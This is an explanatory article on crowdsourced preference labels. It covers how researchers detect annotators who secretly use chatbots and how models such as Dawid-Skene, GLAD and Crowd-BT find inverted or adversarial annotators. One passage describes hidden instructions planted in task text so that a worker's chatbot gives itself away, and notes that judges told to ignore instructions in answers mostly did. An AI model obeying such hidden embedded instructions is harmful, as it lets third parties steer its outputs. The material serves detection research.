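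*SynthAVE* (2026) found correlations of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families on a product-labeling task. At a correlation of 0.34, five workers who consult five different families provide 2.1 effective votes, and adding more families could not raise the total above 2.9.

### Can anyone tell when an annotator used AI?

Most detection methods look for traces of AI-written text, which a preference label doesn't contain because it is just a click. Prolific's detector, for example, screens only open-ended answers. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions for payment, about the same rate as for unassisted ones.

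Text analysis can help when annotators also write explanations, but general-purpose detectors have been unreliable. In 2023, GPTZero detected only six of ten summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues had generated with ChatGPT. According to the documents Cox obtained, people who check contractors' work must not use such detectors. They look instead for repetitive words, typical AI punctuation and very fast work. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that patterns across all of a person's answers also reveal AI use.

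Even an accurate detector wrongly flags many submissions for each one it rightly flags when AI use is rare. If a detector correctly classifies 97% of AI-assisted submissions and 97% of the others, and 1% of all submissions are AI-assisted, only a quarter of the submissions it flags will be AI-assisted. If a third of all submissions are AI-assisted, 94% of the flagged ones will be.

Speed is a poor sign of AI use. Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took a median of 10 minutes, compared with 6 for the others, although the difference could be due to chance. Flagging participants who often switched browser tabs classified 80% of them correctly, but its F1 score, which penalizes both missed users and false alarms, was only 0.55 out of 1. Copying the survey text and pasting in new text was a better signal. But an annotator who only needs to know which answer is better doesn't have to paste anything,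 and one who takes a screenshot of the task doesn't have to copy the text either.

Asking workers whether they used AI doesn't work well. In the follow-up on Prolific, only 11 of 31 workers whom strict checks had identified as AI users admitted it. Asking workers not to use AI, and showing the text as an image so that they couldn't copy it, reduced estimated use from 28% to 16%. But blocking copy and paste can also lead workers to give careless answers instead of AI ones. When Xu and Malkin did this on Mechanical Turk, 29% of the responses were irrelevant or just "yes" or "no."

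A hidden instruction is text that workers copy along with the task without seeing it. It might tell a chatbot to use an unusual word in its explanation or to choose a particular answer. It works only if the chatbot obeys, and strong judges mostly ignored the notes in Subramanian's test. But he had told them to ignore instructions inside the answers, so a worker's chatbot might be easier to catch. Xu and Malkin had some success with questions that chatbots answer in a characteristic way. Asked for the shape of a red ball, 80% of suspected AI users wrote "sphere" or "spherical," while 69% of the others wrote "round" or "circle."

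For labels without any text, the most promising approach is to compare an annotator's choices with those of a known model. High agreement alone is weak evidence that the annotator used the model, because a good annotator and a good model should agree on most pairs. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) measures what information an annotator's choices contain beyond the model's. The method groups questions by the model's answer, then checks within each group whether the annotator's answers match other workers' answers more often on the same question than across two different questions.

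Suppose the model picks answer A on a group of pairs, and A is better in 80% of them. Two honest workers who are each right 75% of the time agree on 62.5% of these pairs. One worker's choice on one pair matches the other's choice on a different pair 54.5% of the time. An honest worker's score is the difference between these two rates, 0.08. Someone who copies the model picks A every time, so they match an honest worker equally often in both comparisons and score zero. The gap between the two scores is small, so the method needs many labels from each annotator.

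In Zhang and colleagues' simulations on two subjective labeling datasets, this method was the most robust of those they compared when crowds mixed honest workers and cheaters. It works best when the researcher has answers from the same model the cheaters used. It is less reliable against workers who look at the question before deciding whether to copy the model's answer.

Gold questions can sharpen the comparison if the researcher chooses pairs that a popular model gets wrong. An annotator who is right 60% of the time on such pairs would miss all of a set of ten about once in 10,000 attempts, whereas someone who copies that model would miss all ten. A worker who uses a different model would miss fewer and might pass the check.

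## How does the Dawid-Skene model find inverted annotators without an answer key?

The Dawid-Skene model compares the annotators with one another. Two accurate annotators agree on most pairs, and an inverted annotator disagrees with both of them more often than someone guessing at random would. If the annotators' errors are independent, these agreement rates are enough to estimate how far each one's accuracy is from one half. But the labels alone can't show which of two opposing groups is right, so the model also needs outside evidence, such as a few gold questions or good reason to think the annotators are accurate on average.

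### Hidden answers and confusion matrices

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), Dawid and Skene set out to estimate each doctor's error rates from patient records without knowing the true answers. Several doctors might take the same patient's history and write down different answers.

In the Dawid-Skene model, each item has an unobserved true category, and category $k$ occurs with frequency $\pi_k$. Each annotator $j$ has a confusion matrix whose entry $\theta_{jkl}$ is the probability that the annotator gives label $l$ to an item of true category $k$. The model assumes that annotators' labels are conditionally independent given the true category, so among items of the same category, one annotator's error doesn't make another's more or less likely.

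Preference labels have two categories, "first answer better" and "second answer better," so two probabilities determine each annotator's confusion matrix. $\alpha$ is the chance of choosing the first answer when it is better, and $\beta$ is the chance of choosing the second when it is better. If each position holds the better answer equally often, the annotator's accuracy $p$ is the average of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Someone who always clicks the first answer has $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, while an inverted annotator may have both near zero.

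The same approach works for rating scales. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) describes a version that treats each grade as a separate category, which requires 20 free parameters per annotator on a five-point scale. An annotator who read the scale backwards would have a high probability of giving a 1 to items that deserve a 5 and a 5 to items that deserve a 1.

Let $l_{ij}$ be annotator $j$'s label on item $i$. The likelihood, which is the probability of all the observed labels, is

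$$L=\prod_i\sum_k \pi_k\prod_j\theta_{j,k,l_{ij}},$$

where the inner product covers only the annotators who labeled item $i$. For each item, one takes every possible true category in turn, multiplies its frequency by the probability of the labels the item received, and adds up the results. The aim is to find the frequencies and confusion matrices that make $L$ as large as possible.

This would be easy if either half of the problem were already solved. With the true answers, one could count each annotator's errors. With the confusion matrices, one could work out the probable answers from Bayes' rule. Expectation-maximization, or EM, alternates between the two. The expectation step uses the current matrices to calculate the probability that item $i$ belongs to category $k$:

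$$\mu_{ik}=\frac{\pi_k\prod_j\theta_{j,k,l_{ij}}}{\sum_{k'}\pi_{k'}\prod_j\theta_{j,k',l_{ij}}}.$$

The maximization step then treats these probabilities as fractional counts and updates the frequencies and matrices:

$$\pi_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\mu_{ik},\qquad \theta_{jkl}=\frac{\sum_i\mu_{ik}\,\mathbf 1[l_{ij}=l]}{\sum_i\mu_{ik}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of items, the sums for $\theta_{jkl}$ cover the items that annotator $j$ labeled, and $\mathbf 1[l_{ij}=l]$ is 1 when the label was $l$ and 0 otherwise. The first round usually starts from majority votes.

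Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure," but it is sure only in that no round can lower the likelihood. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) points out that the likelihood can have several peaks, which makes it hard to guarantee how good the final solution is.

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which the model's result differs from the majority vote. Two of three annotators put an item in category 1, but the model gives that category a probability of only 11%. The probability is low because just 20% of items belong to category 1 and the dissenting annotator misses only 10% of them.

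### Three annotators, one of them inverted

Suppose three annotators label the same large set of pairs with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The better answer appears equally often in each position, and the annotators' errors are independent. Annotators 1 and 2 then agree on $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=74\%$ of pairs. Annotators 1 and 3 agree on 26%, and annotators 2 and 3 on 32%. Someone guessing at random would agree with each of them on 50%.

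To recover the accuracies from these three figures, let $s=2p-1$, which is 1 for a perfect annotator, 0 for a guesser and −1 for one who is always wrong. Let $c$ be twice the agreement rate minus one. Independence implies that $c_{12}=s_1s_2$, and likewise for the other two pairs of annotators. The agreement rates give $c_{12}=0.48$, $c_{13}=-0.48$ and $c_{23}=-0.36$, so

$$s_1^2=\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}=\frac{0.48\times(-0.48)}{-0.36}=0.64.$$

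If annotator 1 is better than chance, $s_1$ is 0.8 and their accuracy is 0.9. Dividing $c_{12}$ and $c_{13}$ by 0.8 then gives $s_2=0.6$ and $s_3=-0.6$, so annotators 2 and 3 have accuracies of 0.8 and 0.2. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) builds a complete estimation method on this formula. The method is not iterative and can update as new labels arrive.

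EM reaches the same answer more slowly. The table shows its accuracy estimates when it starts from majority votes and has enough pairs that chance variation is negligible.

| Stage | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| After 1 round | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| After 3 rounds | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.22 |
| After 7 rounds | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
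| Final value | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

At first, annotator 2 looks better than annotator 1 because annotator 3's wrong votes are part of the majority. As the model's estimate of annotator 3's accuracy falls, it begins to count those votes as evidence for the opposite label, and it correctly ranks annotator 1 above annotator 2.

A plain majority vote of the three annotators is right on 77.2% of pairs. Dropping annotator 3 raises accuracy to 90%, because annotator 1 has the larger weight and decides every disagreement with annotator 2. Reversing annotator 3's votes instead of dropping them raises accuracy to 92.8%.

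The reversal changes the outcome on the 26% of pairs where the other two annotators disagree and annotator 3's vote decides the majority. It also changes which labels deserve the most confidence. When the other two agree, their answer is right 99.3% of the time if annotator 3 disagrees with them, but 90% of the time if annotator 3 agrees.

### Why the labels also fit the opposite answer

The formula gives only $s_1^2$, so $s_1$ could equally be −0.8. In that case the accuracies are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, only annotator 3 is right more often than wrong, and every recovered answer is reversed. All three agreement rates stay the same, because reversing the sign of every $s$ leaves each product unchanged.

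The full model has the same ambiguity. Swapping the two true categories everywhere, along with their frequencies and the matching rows of each confusion matrix, only reorders the terms of the sum inside the likelihood. The original and swapped solutions therefore fit the data equally well, no matter how many labels there are.

Bonald and Combes prove that, when annotators make independent errors at a fixed rate, it is possible to identify the true solution if at least three annotators do better or worse than chance and average accuracy is above one half. In the example, the average is 0.63 in the true solution and 0.37 in the reversed one. The closer the average is to one half, the more data it takes to tell the two apart. Their lower bound on the number of items any method needs includes a term that quadruples when the sum of the $s$ values halves.

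Average accuracy can exceed one half even when most annotators are wrong more often than right. Suppose one annotator is right 95% of the time and the other two are right 40% of the time, for an average of 58%. EM started from majority votes then estimates their accuracies as 5%, 60% and 60%, because the two weakly inverted annotators dominate the majority vote. A researcher who trusts that average accuracy exceeds one half should therefore check the estimated average after EM finishes, and reverse the whole solution if it is below one half.

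Gold questions are a safer way to choose between the true solution and the reversed one. In the example with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the recovered answers are right 92.8% of the time in the true solution and 7.2% in the reversed one. Choosing the solution that matches the known answers on at least two of three gold pairs would pick the true one 98.5% of the time.

*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels to set the starting values of a Dawid-Skene model, along with a prior assumption that annotators are more often right than wrong. The only annotators were two language models, which gives just one agreement rate. A rate of 74% is consistent with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, but also with accuracies of 0.98 and 0.75, so the results must depend heavily on the human labels and the prior.

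### When shared errors make honest annotators look inverted

An anchor fixes the direction only if the rest of the model is right, and independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, show what replaces the simple product when it does. In the notation used here, the relationship becomes

$$c_{jk}=s_js_k+4\,\mathrm{Cov}(e_j,e_k),$$

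where $e_j$ is annotator $j$'s chance of being wrong on a given item. The covariance is positive when two annotators tend to go wrong on the same items. They then agree more often than their accuracies imply, and a model that assumes independence attributes the extra agreement to skill.

Suppose three of five annotators always choose the longer answer, which is better on only 40% of pairs. The other two read carefully, and each has an 80% chance of being right on any pair, independently of the other. The five annotators' average accuracy is 56%, which is better than chance.

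| Who is compared | Agreement | Agreement if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators who choose by length | 100% | 52% |
| One who chooses by length and one careful reader | 44% | 44% |
| Two careful readers | 68% | 68% |

The Dawid-Skene model fits these labels best by treating the longer answer as correct. It estimates an accuracy of 100% for the three annotators who choose by length and 44% for the two careful readers, so the careful readers look inverted. The recovered labels are right on 40% of pairs, although either careful reader alone would have been right on 80%. The estimated accuracies average well above one half, so checking the average doesn't reveal the problem.

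The mismatch can be detected because, if errors are independent, the formula for $s^2$ gives the same result whichever two colleagues an annotator is compared with. Here, comparing a careful reader with two of the length-choosers gives 0.014, while comparing the same reader with one length-chooser and the other careful reader gives the correct value, 0.36. Bonald and Combes' method would use the comparison that gives 0.014, because it picks the two colleagues whose agreement is furthest from chance.

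The discrepancy shows that some annotators share errors, but not which annotators they are. If the length-choosers are right, only one pair agrees too often, the two careful readers, compared with three pairs if the careful readers are right. Choosing the explanation with fewer exceptions would give the wrong answer here.

Gold questions would resolve this quickly. An annotator who is right 40% of the time has a 99% chance of missing at least one of five gold questions, and a miss would be hard to reconcile with an estimated accuracy of 100%.

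*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) combines labels from many rough sources, including simple rules, databases and crowdworkers. It estimates each source's accuracy from how often the sources agree. It also estimates the dependencies between sources, because ignoring them had skewed the accuracy estimates.

Dawid and Skene's model also has trouble with inverted slices. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) notes that the model assumes each annotator has "constant behavior," with the same error rates on every kind of item. Suppose five annotators are right 80% of the time in general but only 40% of the time on one slice. All five choose the wrong answer on about 8% of the pairs in that slice, and the model gives each of those answers a 99.9% probability of being right. Annotators can also share errors because they copy the same AI judge.

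### Allowing for difficult items

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added the difficulty of each item. In their model, GLAD, annotator $i$ labels item $j$ correctly with probability

$$\sigma(a_ib_j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_ib_j}},$$

where $a_i$ is the annotator's ability and $b_j$, which is always positive, is how easy the item is. Ability is negative for an inverted annotator, like the reliability parameter in some Bradley-Terry models.

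In the GLAD paper's simulation of 50 labelers and 1,000 images, half of them hard, GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, Dawid-Skene 8.4% and majority vote 11.2%. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad labelers as 25 to 1, but majority vote would almost never fail with so many good labelers. Its error rate fits the reverse ratio, with most labelers right on only 54% of hard images. None of the labelers was inverted, so the comparison shows the value of modeling difficulty but doesn't test the detection of inversion.

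In a second experiment, twenty Mechanical Turk workers judged whether smiles in 160 photographs were genuine. GLAD's answers matched those of two experts on 78% of the photographs, versus 72% for majority vote. The researchers then added up to 750 labels from simulated annotators who tended to give the opposite of the truth. GLAD estimated negative abilities for these annotators and its accuracy held up, while majority vote's fell steeply.

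GLAD still needs an anchor to favor the correct solution over the reversed one. Whitehill and colleagues used a prior that favors positive abilities, and suggested fixing the answers to any items whose true labels are known. They report that 50 random starting points led to almost identical accuracy, but all 50 had abilities of zero or more, so the test didn't cover starts near the reversed solution.

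The model can't represent an inverted slice either. Because $b_j$ is always positive, an annotator with positive ability has a better than even chance of labeling each item correctly. Subramanian and colleagues' model is more flexible, and in their simulations its performance fell considerably only when a large proportion of the added annotators consistently reversed the true labels.

### Separating guessers from inverted annotators

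Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, wanted to remove people who answer at random. They score each annotator by

$$S_j=(\alpha_j+\beta_j-1)^2,$$

which is 0 for someone whose labels don't depend on the true answer and 1 for someone who is always right. Always clicking the first answer also scores 0. Their algorithm repeatedly removes annotators with low scores and re-estimates the labels from those who remain.

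Squaring removes the sign, so an annotator who is always wrong also scores 1. Annotators 2 and 3 in the example, with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.2, both score 0.36. Raykar and Yu intended this, because Dawid and Skene's procedure can reverse an inverted annotator's labels and use the information in them. Someone looking for inverted annotators should check whether $\alpha+\beta$ is below 1.

### Reading accuracies from a matrix

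Spectral methods use all the agreement rates at once. The values $c_{jk}$ form a square table with one row and one column per annotator. If errors are independent, every entry off the diagonal is the product $s_js_k$, so one number per annotator determines all of these entries. The table's leading eigenvector estimates those numbers up to an overall scale and sign, and inverted annotators have the opposite sign from accurate ones. Because the overall sign is unknown, the eigenvector doesn't show which of the two groups is accurate.

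Bonald and Combes describe several methods of this kind, including one that starts EM from a spectral estimate. A good starting point reduces the risk that EM stops at a poor solution.

Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, allow some entries in the table to be badly wrong without knowing which ones, and prove when the rest can still be recovered. In the example with five annotators, three of the ten distinct entries are wrong. These are the entries for pairs of length-choosers, and they agree perfectly with one another.

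### Annotators who can do anything

Dawid and Skene's model can handle an annotator who is wrong 80% of the time at random. It doesn't fit someone who labels most pairs honestly and lies about a few, or who coordinates with others. Three groups of researchers have tried to allow for such annotators, and each relies on a different assumption about the other annotators.

Kleindessner and Awasthi estimate the covariances between annotators' errors together with the error rates. They assume that at least $n/2+2$ of the $n$ annotators have a constant accuracy above one half and make independent errors. With twelve annotators, eight have to meet these conditions, and the other four can do anything, including collude. If only half the annotators meet them, the same agreement rates can fit two solutions in which opposite halves of the annotators are reliable.

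Their guarantee is also weak for small datasets. The bound on the error in the estimated accuracies shrinks with the fourth root of the error in the agreement rates, so halving the bound takes about 256 times as many pairs. The method may perform much better than the bound, and in their experiments it clearly outperformed existing methods when there were adversaries.

Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, look for outliers. When annotators disagree on an item, the simpler of their two algorithms gives each side a penalty of 1, split equally among the annotators on that side. If four people choose one answer and one chooses the other, each of the four gets 0.25 and the dissenter gets 1. Annotators with a high average penalty are suspects.

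Removing up to ten workers in this way improved accuracy by 9.8% on average across five real datasets and six ways of combining labels. This is some of the best evidence that filtering helps outside simulations, but it doesn't show that the removed workers were inverted. The method also depends on an honest majority. In the example with five annotators, it would penalize each careful reader more than each annotator who chose by length whenever the two groups disagreed.

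An honest majority offers only partial protection. Jagabathula and colleagues prove that a group of capable adversaries can imitate an equal number of honest workers so well that no one can distinguish the two groups by their labels. On some items, no method using only the labels can then beat a random guess.

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) presents a method that doesn't need an honest majority, but the organizer has to rate a few items. Raters score the quality of individual items, and the goal is to select the best items. Reliable raters roughly agree with one another, so they form a large cluster. If they make up at least a fifth of the crowd, there can be at most five separate clusters of that size, and the organizer can use their own ratings to decide which one to trust.

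They also explain why those ratings are necessary. If fewer than half the raters are reliable, an adversary can create false raters who behave exactly like the honest ones, but with the items shuffled. Both groups would be equally consistent, so only outside evidence could distinguish them.

The number of items the organizer has to rate doesn't grow with the size of the crowd, and neither does the number each worker has to rate if there are as many items as workers. In the guarantee, halving the fraction of reliable workers multiplies the number per worker by eight, and halving the tolerated loss of quality multiplies it by sixteen. The same idea would work well in the example with five annotators, because the organizer's judgments on a few pairs would agree more with the careful readers' labels.

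### Two adversaries among twelve annotators

Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, tested Dawid-Skene in a simulation of workers who check whether a product belongs in a category. The twelve annotators included five experts with accuracies between 0.85 and 0.97, five mediocre annotators between 0.58 and 0.72, and two adversarial annotators between 0.35 and 0.50. Each run had 1,500 items, and the table gives the average share of correct labels over 60 runs with five labels per item.

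| Annotators | Majority vote | Additive weights | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two adversaries among twelve | 87.3% | 88.1% | 94.4% |
| Adversaries replaced by mediocre annotators | 91.1% | 91.1% | 94.6% |
| Two adversaries, with more missed positives than false alarms | 84.1% | 84.4% | 95.0% |

Replacing two mediocre annotators with adversaries reduced majority vote's performance by 3.8 percentage points and Dawid-Skene's by only 0.2. About half of Dawid-Skene's advantage remained without adversaries, because it also gives experts more weight than mediocre annotators. Its lead was largest when annotators missed products that belonged in the category more often than they accepted ones that didn't, because a confusion matrix can record the two error rates separately.

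The simulated "adversaries" were barely inverted. At an accuracy of 0.425, the midpoint of their range, a label carries 0.02 bits of information, compared with 0.56 bits for an expert at 0.91. Reversing such labels gains almost nothing, so the simulation mainly shows that Dawid-Skene can ignore bad annotators. The simulated errors were also independent, as the model requires. Passonneau and Carpenter found no sign of adversarial labeling in any of the datasets they had collected, so the evidence that these models can exploit strongly inverted annotators still comes mainly from simulations.

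The additive weights come from a rule that Beskorovainyi had used in a real labeling system. Each annotator starts with a weight of 1, gains 0.1 for agreeing with the weighted consensus and loses 0.1 for disagreeing, within limits of 0 and 2. The weight of anyone who agrees more than half the time drifts towards 2, so experts and mediocre annotators end up with the same weight. Weights can't become negative, so the rule can ignore an inverted annotator's labels but never reverse them. With only three labels per item, it didn't even ignore them, and the inverted annotators finished with a median weight of 1.9.

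Beskorovainyi also trained a simple text classifier on the labels from each method and tested it against correct labels. With five labels per item, its F1 score was 0.970 after majority vote and 0.988 after Dawid-Skene, compared with 0.997 when all the training labels were correct.

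## Do crowdsourcing methods for pairwise comparisons work on preference data?

In simulations, crowdsourcing methods for pairwise comparisons can find inverted annotators and make use of their labels, as long as each item appears in many comparisons and something indicates which direction is right. On real data, they usually do only slightly better than treating all annotators equally. In the main test on real preference data, this approach produced better language models, but the test didn't show that any annotator was inverted. Most preference datasets also compare each answer only once, which removes the main advantage of these methods.

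That advantage comes from giving each answer a score. Bradley-Terry uses answer B's score both when comparing B with A and when comparing B with C, so a label on one pair is evidence about the other. Dawid and Skene's model treats every pair as a separate item, so its estimate for A and B gives no information about B and C.

### Two ways to add an annotator to Bradley-Terry

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced Crowd-BT, which mixes a correct preference with a reversed one. Each annotator $k$ has a quality $\eta_k$, the probability of reporting the true preference instead of its opposite. If $d$ is the first answer's score minus the second's, the annotator picks the first with probability

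$$\eta_k\,\sigma(d)+(1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(-d).$$

An annotator quality of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. At 0.5, the probability is one half regardless of the gap between the two responses' scores, so the annotator's labels have no effect on the scores. At 0, the model reverses every label.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, instead multiply the gap by the annotator's competence $\gamma_k$, so that the probability is

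$$\sigma(\gamma_k d).$$

They call this model HBTL. The size of $\gamma_k$ measures expertise, since annotators with a larger magnitude see each score with less random error. Its sign measures trustworthiness and is negative for an inverted annotator. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents BoRaEM, which uses the same equation with competences between −1 and 1 but fits it faster. On the paper's largest dataset, BoRaEM took 7 seconds, HBTL took 83 and Crowd-BT took 138.

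The two equations give the same result for an ideal annotator, a guesser and a perfectly inverted annotator, but different results for a partly inverted one. The table gives the chance that a partly inverted annotator picks the better answer.

| Score gap | Crowd-BT, quality 0.2 | HBTL or BoRaEM, competence −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 38% |
| 2 | 27% | 27% |
| 4 | 21% | 12% |
| 8 | 20% | 2% |

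Crowd-BT suits an annotator who reads the scale backwards on 80% of pairs and so still labels a fifth of the most obvious pairs correctly. The competence models suit an annotator who always reads the scale backwards but judges imprecisely.

### Why a negative competence indicates inversion

BoRaEM alternates between estimating scores and competences, using a form of the EM procedure. With the scores fixed, the new competence is

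$$\gamma_k=\frac{\sum_i d_i}{2\sum_i\kappa_i d_i^2},$$

where the sums cover annotator $k$'s labels and $d_i$ is the score of the answer they chose minus the score of the one they rejected. The weight $\kappa_i$ is always positive. It starts at 1/4 and shrinks on pairs where the model already makes a confident prediction.

Since the denominator is positive, the sign of the competence depends only on the total of the gaps. Suppose an annotator labels ten pairs, each with a gap of 1, and picks the lower-scoring answer in eight. The total is $2-8=-6$ and the denominator is 5 in the first round, so the competence is −1.2. BoRaEM's software also pulls each estimate towards zero, which changes this one to −0.86. The adjustment matters more for annotators with few labels. An annotator whose only label is wrong, on a pair with a gap of 1, would get −2 without it and −0.4 with it.

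When BoRaEM re-estimates the scores, a label from an annotator with negative competence raises the score of the answer they rejected. But an annotator can have negative competence and still be right more than half the time. Suppose they are right on ten pairs with a score gap of 0.1 and wrong on two with a gap of 1. Adding the gaps they got right and subtracting the ones they got wrong gives −1, so their competence is negative even though they are right 83% of the time. The model treats mistakes on obvious pairs as strong evidence of inversion, because an able, honest annotator should rarely make them. The annotator may instead misjudge only certain kinds of pairs, so it's worth checking their accuracy as well as the sign of their competence.

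### What happens when most annotators are inverted

As with Dawid-Skene, reversing every score and every competence leaves the fit unchanged. Jin and colleagues start all competences at 1, which assumes that most annotators are trustworthy. Chen and colleagues tested a similar starting point with 100 simulated annotators, who gave 4,000 labels on 400 pairs drawn from 100 objects. The table gives the share of object pairs that each method ordered correctly. The second column gives the expected share of inverted annotators, based on the distribution from which Chen and colleagues drew annotator quality.

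| Average quality | Inverted annotators | Plain Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, assuming everyone is perfect | Crowd-BT, starting from gold pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 3% | 89% | 92% | 92% |
| 0.67 | 25% | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 54% | 85% | 85% |
| 0.33 | 75% | 17% | 11% | 90% |
| 0.17 | 97% | 14% | 12% | 88% |

When 75% of annotators were inverted, Crowd-BT without gold pairs produced an accurate ranking in reverse order. Five gold pairs were enough to prevent this. Chen and colleagues used each annotator's accuracy on the gold pairs as the starting estimate of that annotator's quality. Five answers give a poor estimate of one person's accuracy, but the errors mostly cancel over 100 people.

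The 85% at an average quality of 0.5 depends partly on luck. With such a crowd, only chance variation in the sample favors the true ranking over its reverse, or the reverse over the true ranking. Plain Bradley-Terry's 54% suggests that this sample favored the true ranking.

The same question applies to some of BoRaEM's results. In one set of simulations, Shejole and colleagues drew annotators' competences uniformly from −1 to 1, so about half the annotators were inverted, yet BoRaEM's accuracy stayed high. They also report identical performance on real data whether all competences start at a positive value or at its negative. A ranking and its reverse have the same likelihood but different accuracy, so some step other than maximizing the likelihood must have set the direction.

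When data is sparse, a method can also return the reversed ranking, even if most annotators are honest. In one of Jin and colleagues' simulations, nine annotators each made about 76 comparisons among 20 items, and three of the nine were inverted. Across 100 runs, HBTL's rank correlation with the truth averaged 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.38. Without inverted annotators, the average was 0.81 and the standard deviation was 0.05. Reversed rankings in about 6 of the 100 runs would produce a difference like this.

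### Large gains with simulated adversaries, small ones without

HBTL handled the same one-third of inverted annotators well when it had more data per annotator. In a typical setting, plain Bradley-Terry ordered 93% of item pairs correctly when every annotator was honest and 79% when a third were inverted. HBTL ordered 94% correctly in both cases.

The gains are much smaller with real crowds. Shejole and colleagues' main dataset contains 250,249 judgments by 4,091 workers about which of two faces is older, with the people's real ages as the correct answers. BoRaEM ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, and plain Bradley-Terry ordered 79.01% correctly. There may have been little to correct, because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed gold questions with large age gaps. A worker who consistently picked the younger face would have failed those questions.

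The gains were somewhat larger for reading passages, where workers chose the harder of two texts. Crowd-BT ordered 70.0% of pairs correctly, BoRaEM 69.6% and plain Bradley-Terry 68.0%. Jin and colleagues asked 199 workers which of two countries has more people. For 15 countries, HBTL ordered 94 of the 105 pairs correctly and plain Bradley-Terry 92. These gains don't show that the methods found inverted annotators, since giving careful workers more weight than careless ones would also improve the rankings.

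To test robustness, Shejole and colleagues added simulated annotators to the face data until they made up 44% of the total. Some chose at random, some always favored one side, and some gave inverted or misleading answers. Plain Bradley-Terry performed substantially worse as the share of simulated annotators grew. BoRaEM and HBTL were the most robust, followed by Crowd-BT.

Models that estimate each annotator's competence can do worse than plain Bradley-Terry when no annotator inverts labels. In a simulation with 500 annotators and competences between 0 and 1, BoRaEM, HBTL and Crowd-BT did slightly worse when data were sparse. The sparsest setting had only 2,000 comparisons, or four per annotator, which is far too few to measure anyone's competence. With more data, the competence models did better.

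### Always clicking left is not inversion

Some annotators choose an item because of its position. In *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators in Crowdsourced Ranking*, Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016) modeled each annotator's preferences with a term for how strongly they favor the left side. They then looked for the few annotators whose term wasn't zero, using a procedure designed to keep false alarms to about 10% of those flagged.

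In a dataset on image quality, the method flagged 20 annotators for one reference image. Thirteen of them had clicked left every time, including one who did so 96 times. The labeling page had preselected the left button, so lazy annotators could just accept it. In a smaller face-age dataset, the method flagged 17 of 94 annotators, three of whom had always clicked the same side. The method can also flag people on very little evidence. One of the 36 annotators it flagged in a survey about colleges had labeled only one pair.

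If software randomly places answers on the left or right, an annotator who always clicks left is right half the time. Their competence should therefore be close to zero, and reversing their labels would not improve accuracy.

Position bias can look like inversion when answer placement isn't random. If the better answer is on the right in 70% of pairs, an annotator who always clicks left is correct only 30% of the time and gets a negative competence score. Reversing their labels would make them correct 70% of the time, but only because of the layout. The confusion matrix can still distinguish the two cases, because only an inverted annotator is below 50% accuracy both when the better answer is on the left and when it is on the right.

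Click counts alone aren't enough either. In Xu and colleagues' reading data, two annotators each clicked left on all six of their pairs. The method flagged only the one who agreed with the overall ranking on three pairs. The other agreed on five, and could have seen pairs in which the harder text was usually on the left.

FactorBT, a 2019 model that Shejole and colleagues tested, assumes that an annotator sometimes judges the items and otherwise follows irrelevant features such as position. This fits annotators who click one side when they are tired or unsure. But the least skilled annotator the model can represent ignores the items altogether, so it can give an inverted annotator's labels less weight but can't reverse them.

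### Dawid-Skene on MultiPref and HelpSteer2

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied Dawid and Skene's model to two datasets that developers use to train language models. Their method, RGPO, allows three labels: A is better, B is better, or the two are tied. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs, each with four labels from a pool of 227 annotators. The other dataset, a part of HelpSteer2, has 11,824 pairs but doesn't identify its annotators.

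RGPO scores each annotator by averaging their probabilities of being right when A is better, when B is better, and when the two are tied (the diagonal of their confusion matrix). The mean score on MultiPref was 0.646, and most annotators scored between 0.5 and 0.8. Huang and colleagues attribute the few scores below 0.4 mainly to annotators who had labeled too few pairs for a stable estimate.

These scores can't show whether anyone was inverted, because very different annotators can have the same average. All four annotators in the table score one third. The last row assumes that A is better as often as B.

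| Annotator | Right when one answer is better | Says "tie" | Picks the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses among the three labels at random | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Reverses every preference but recognizes ties | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Always says "tie" | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Always picks A | 50% | 0% | 50% |

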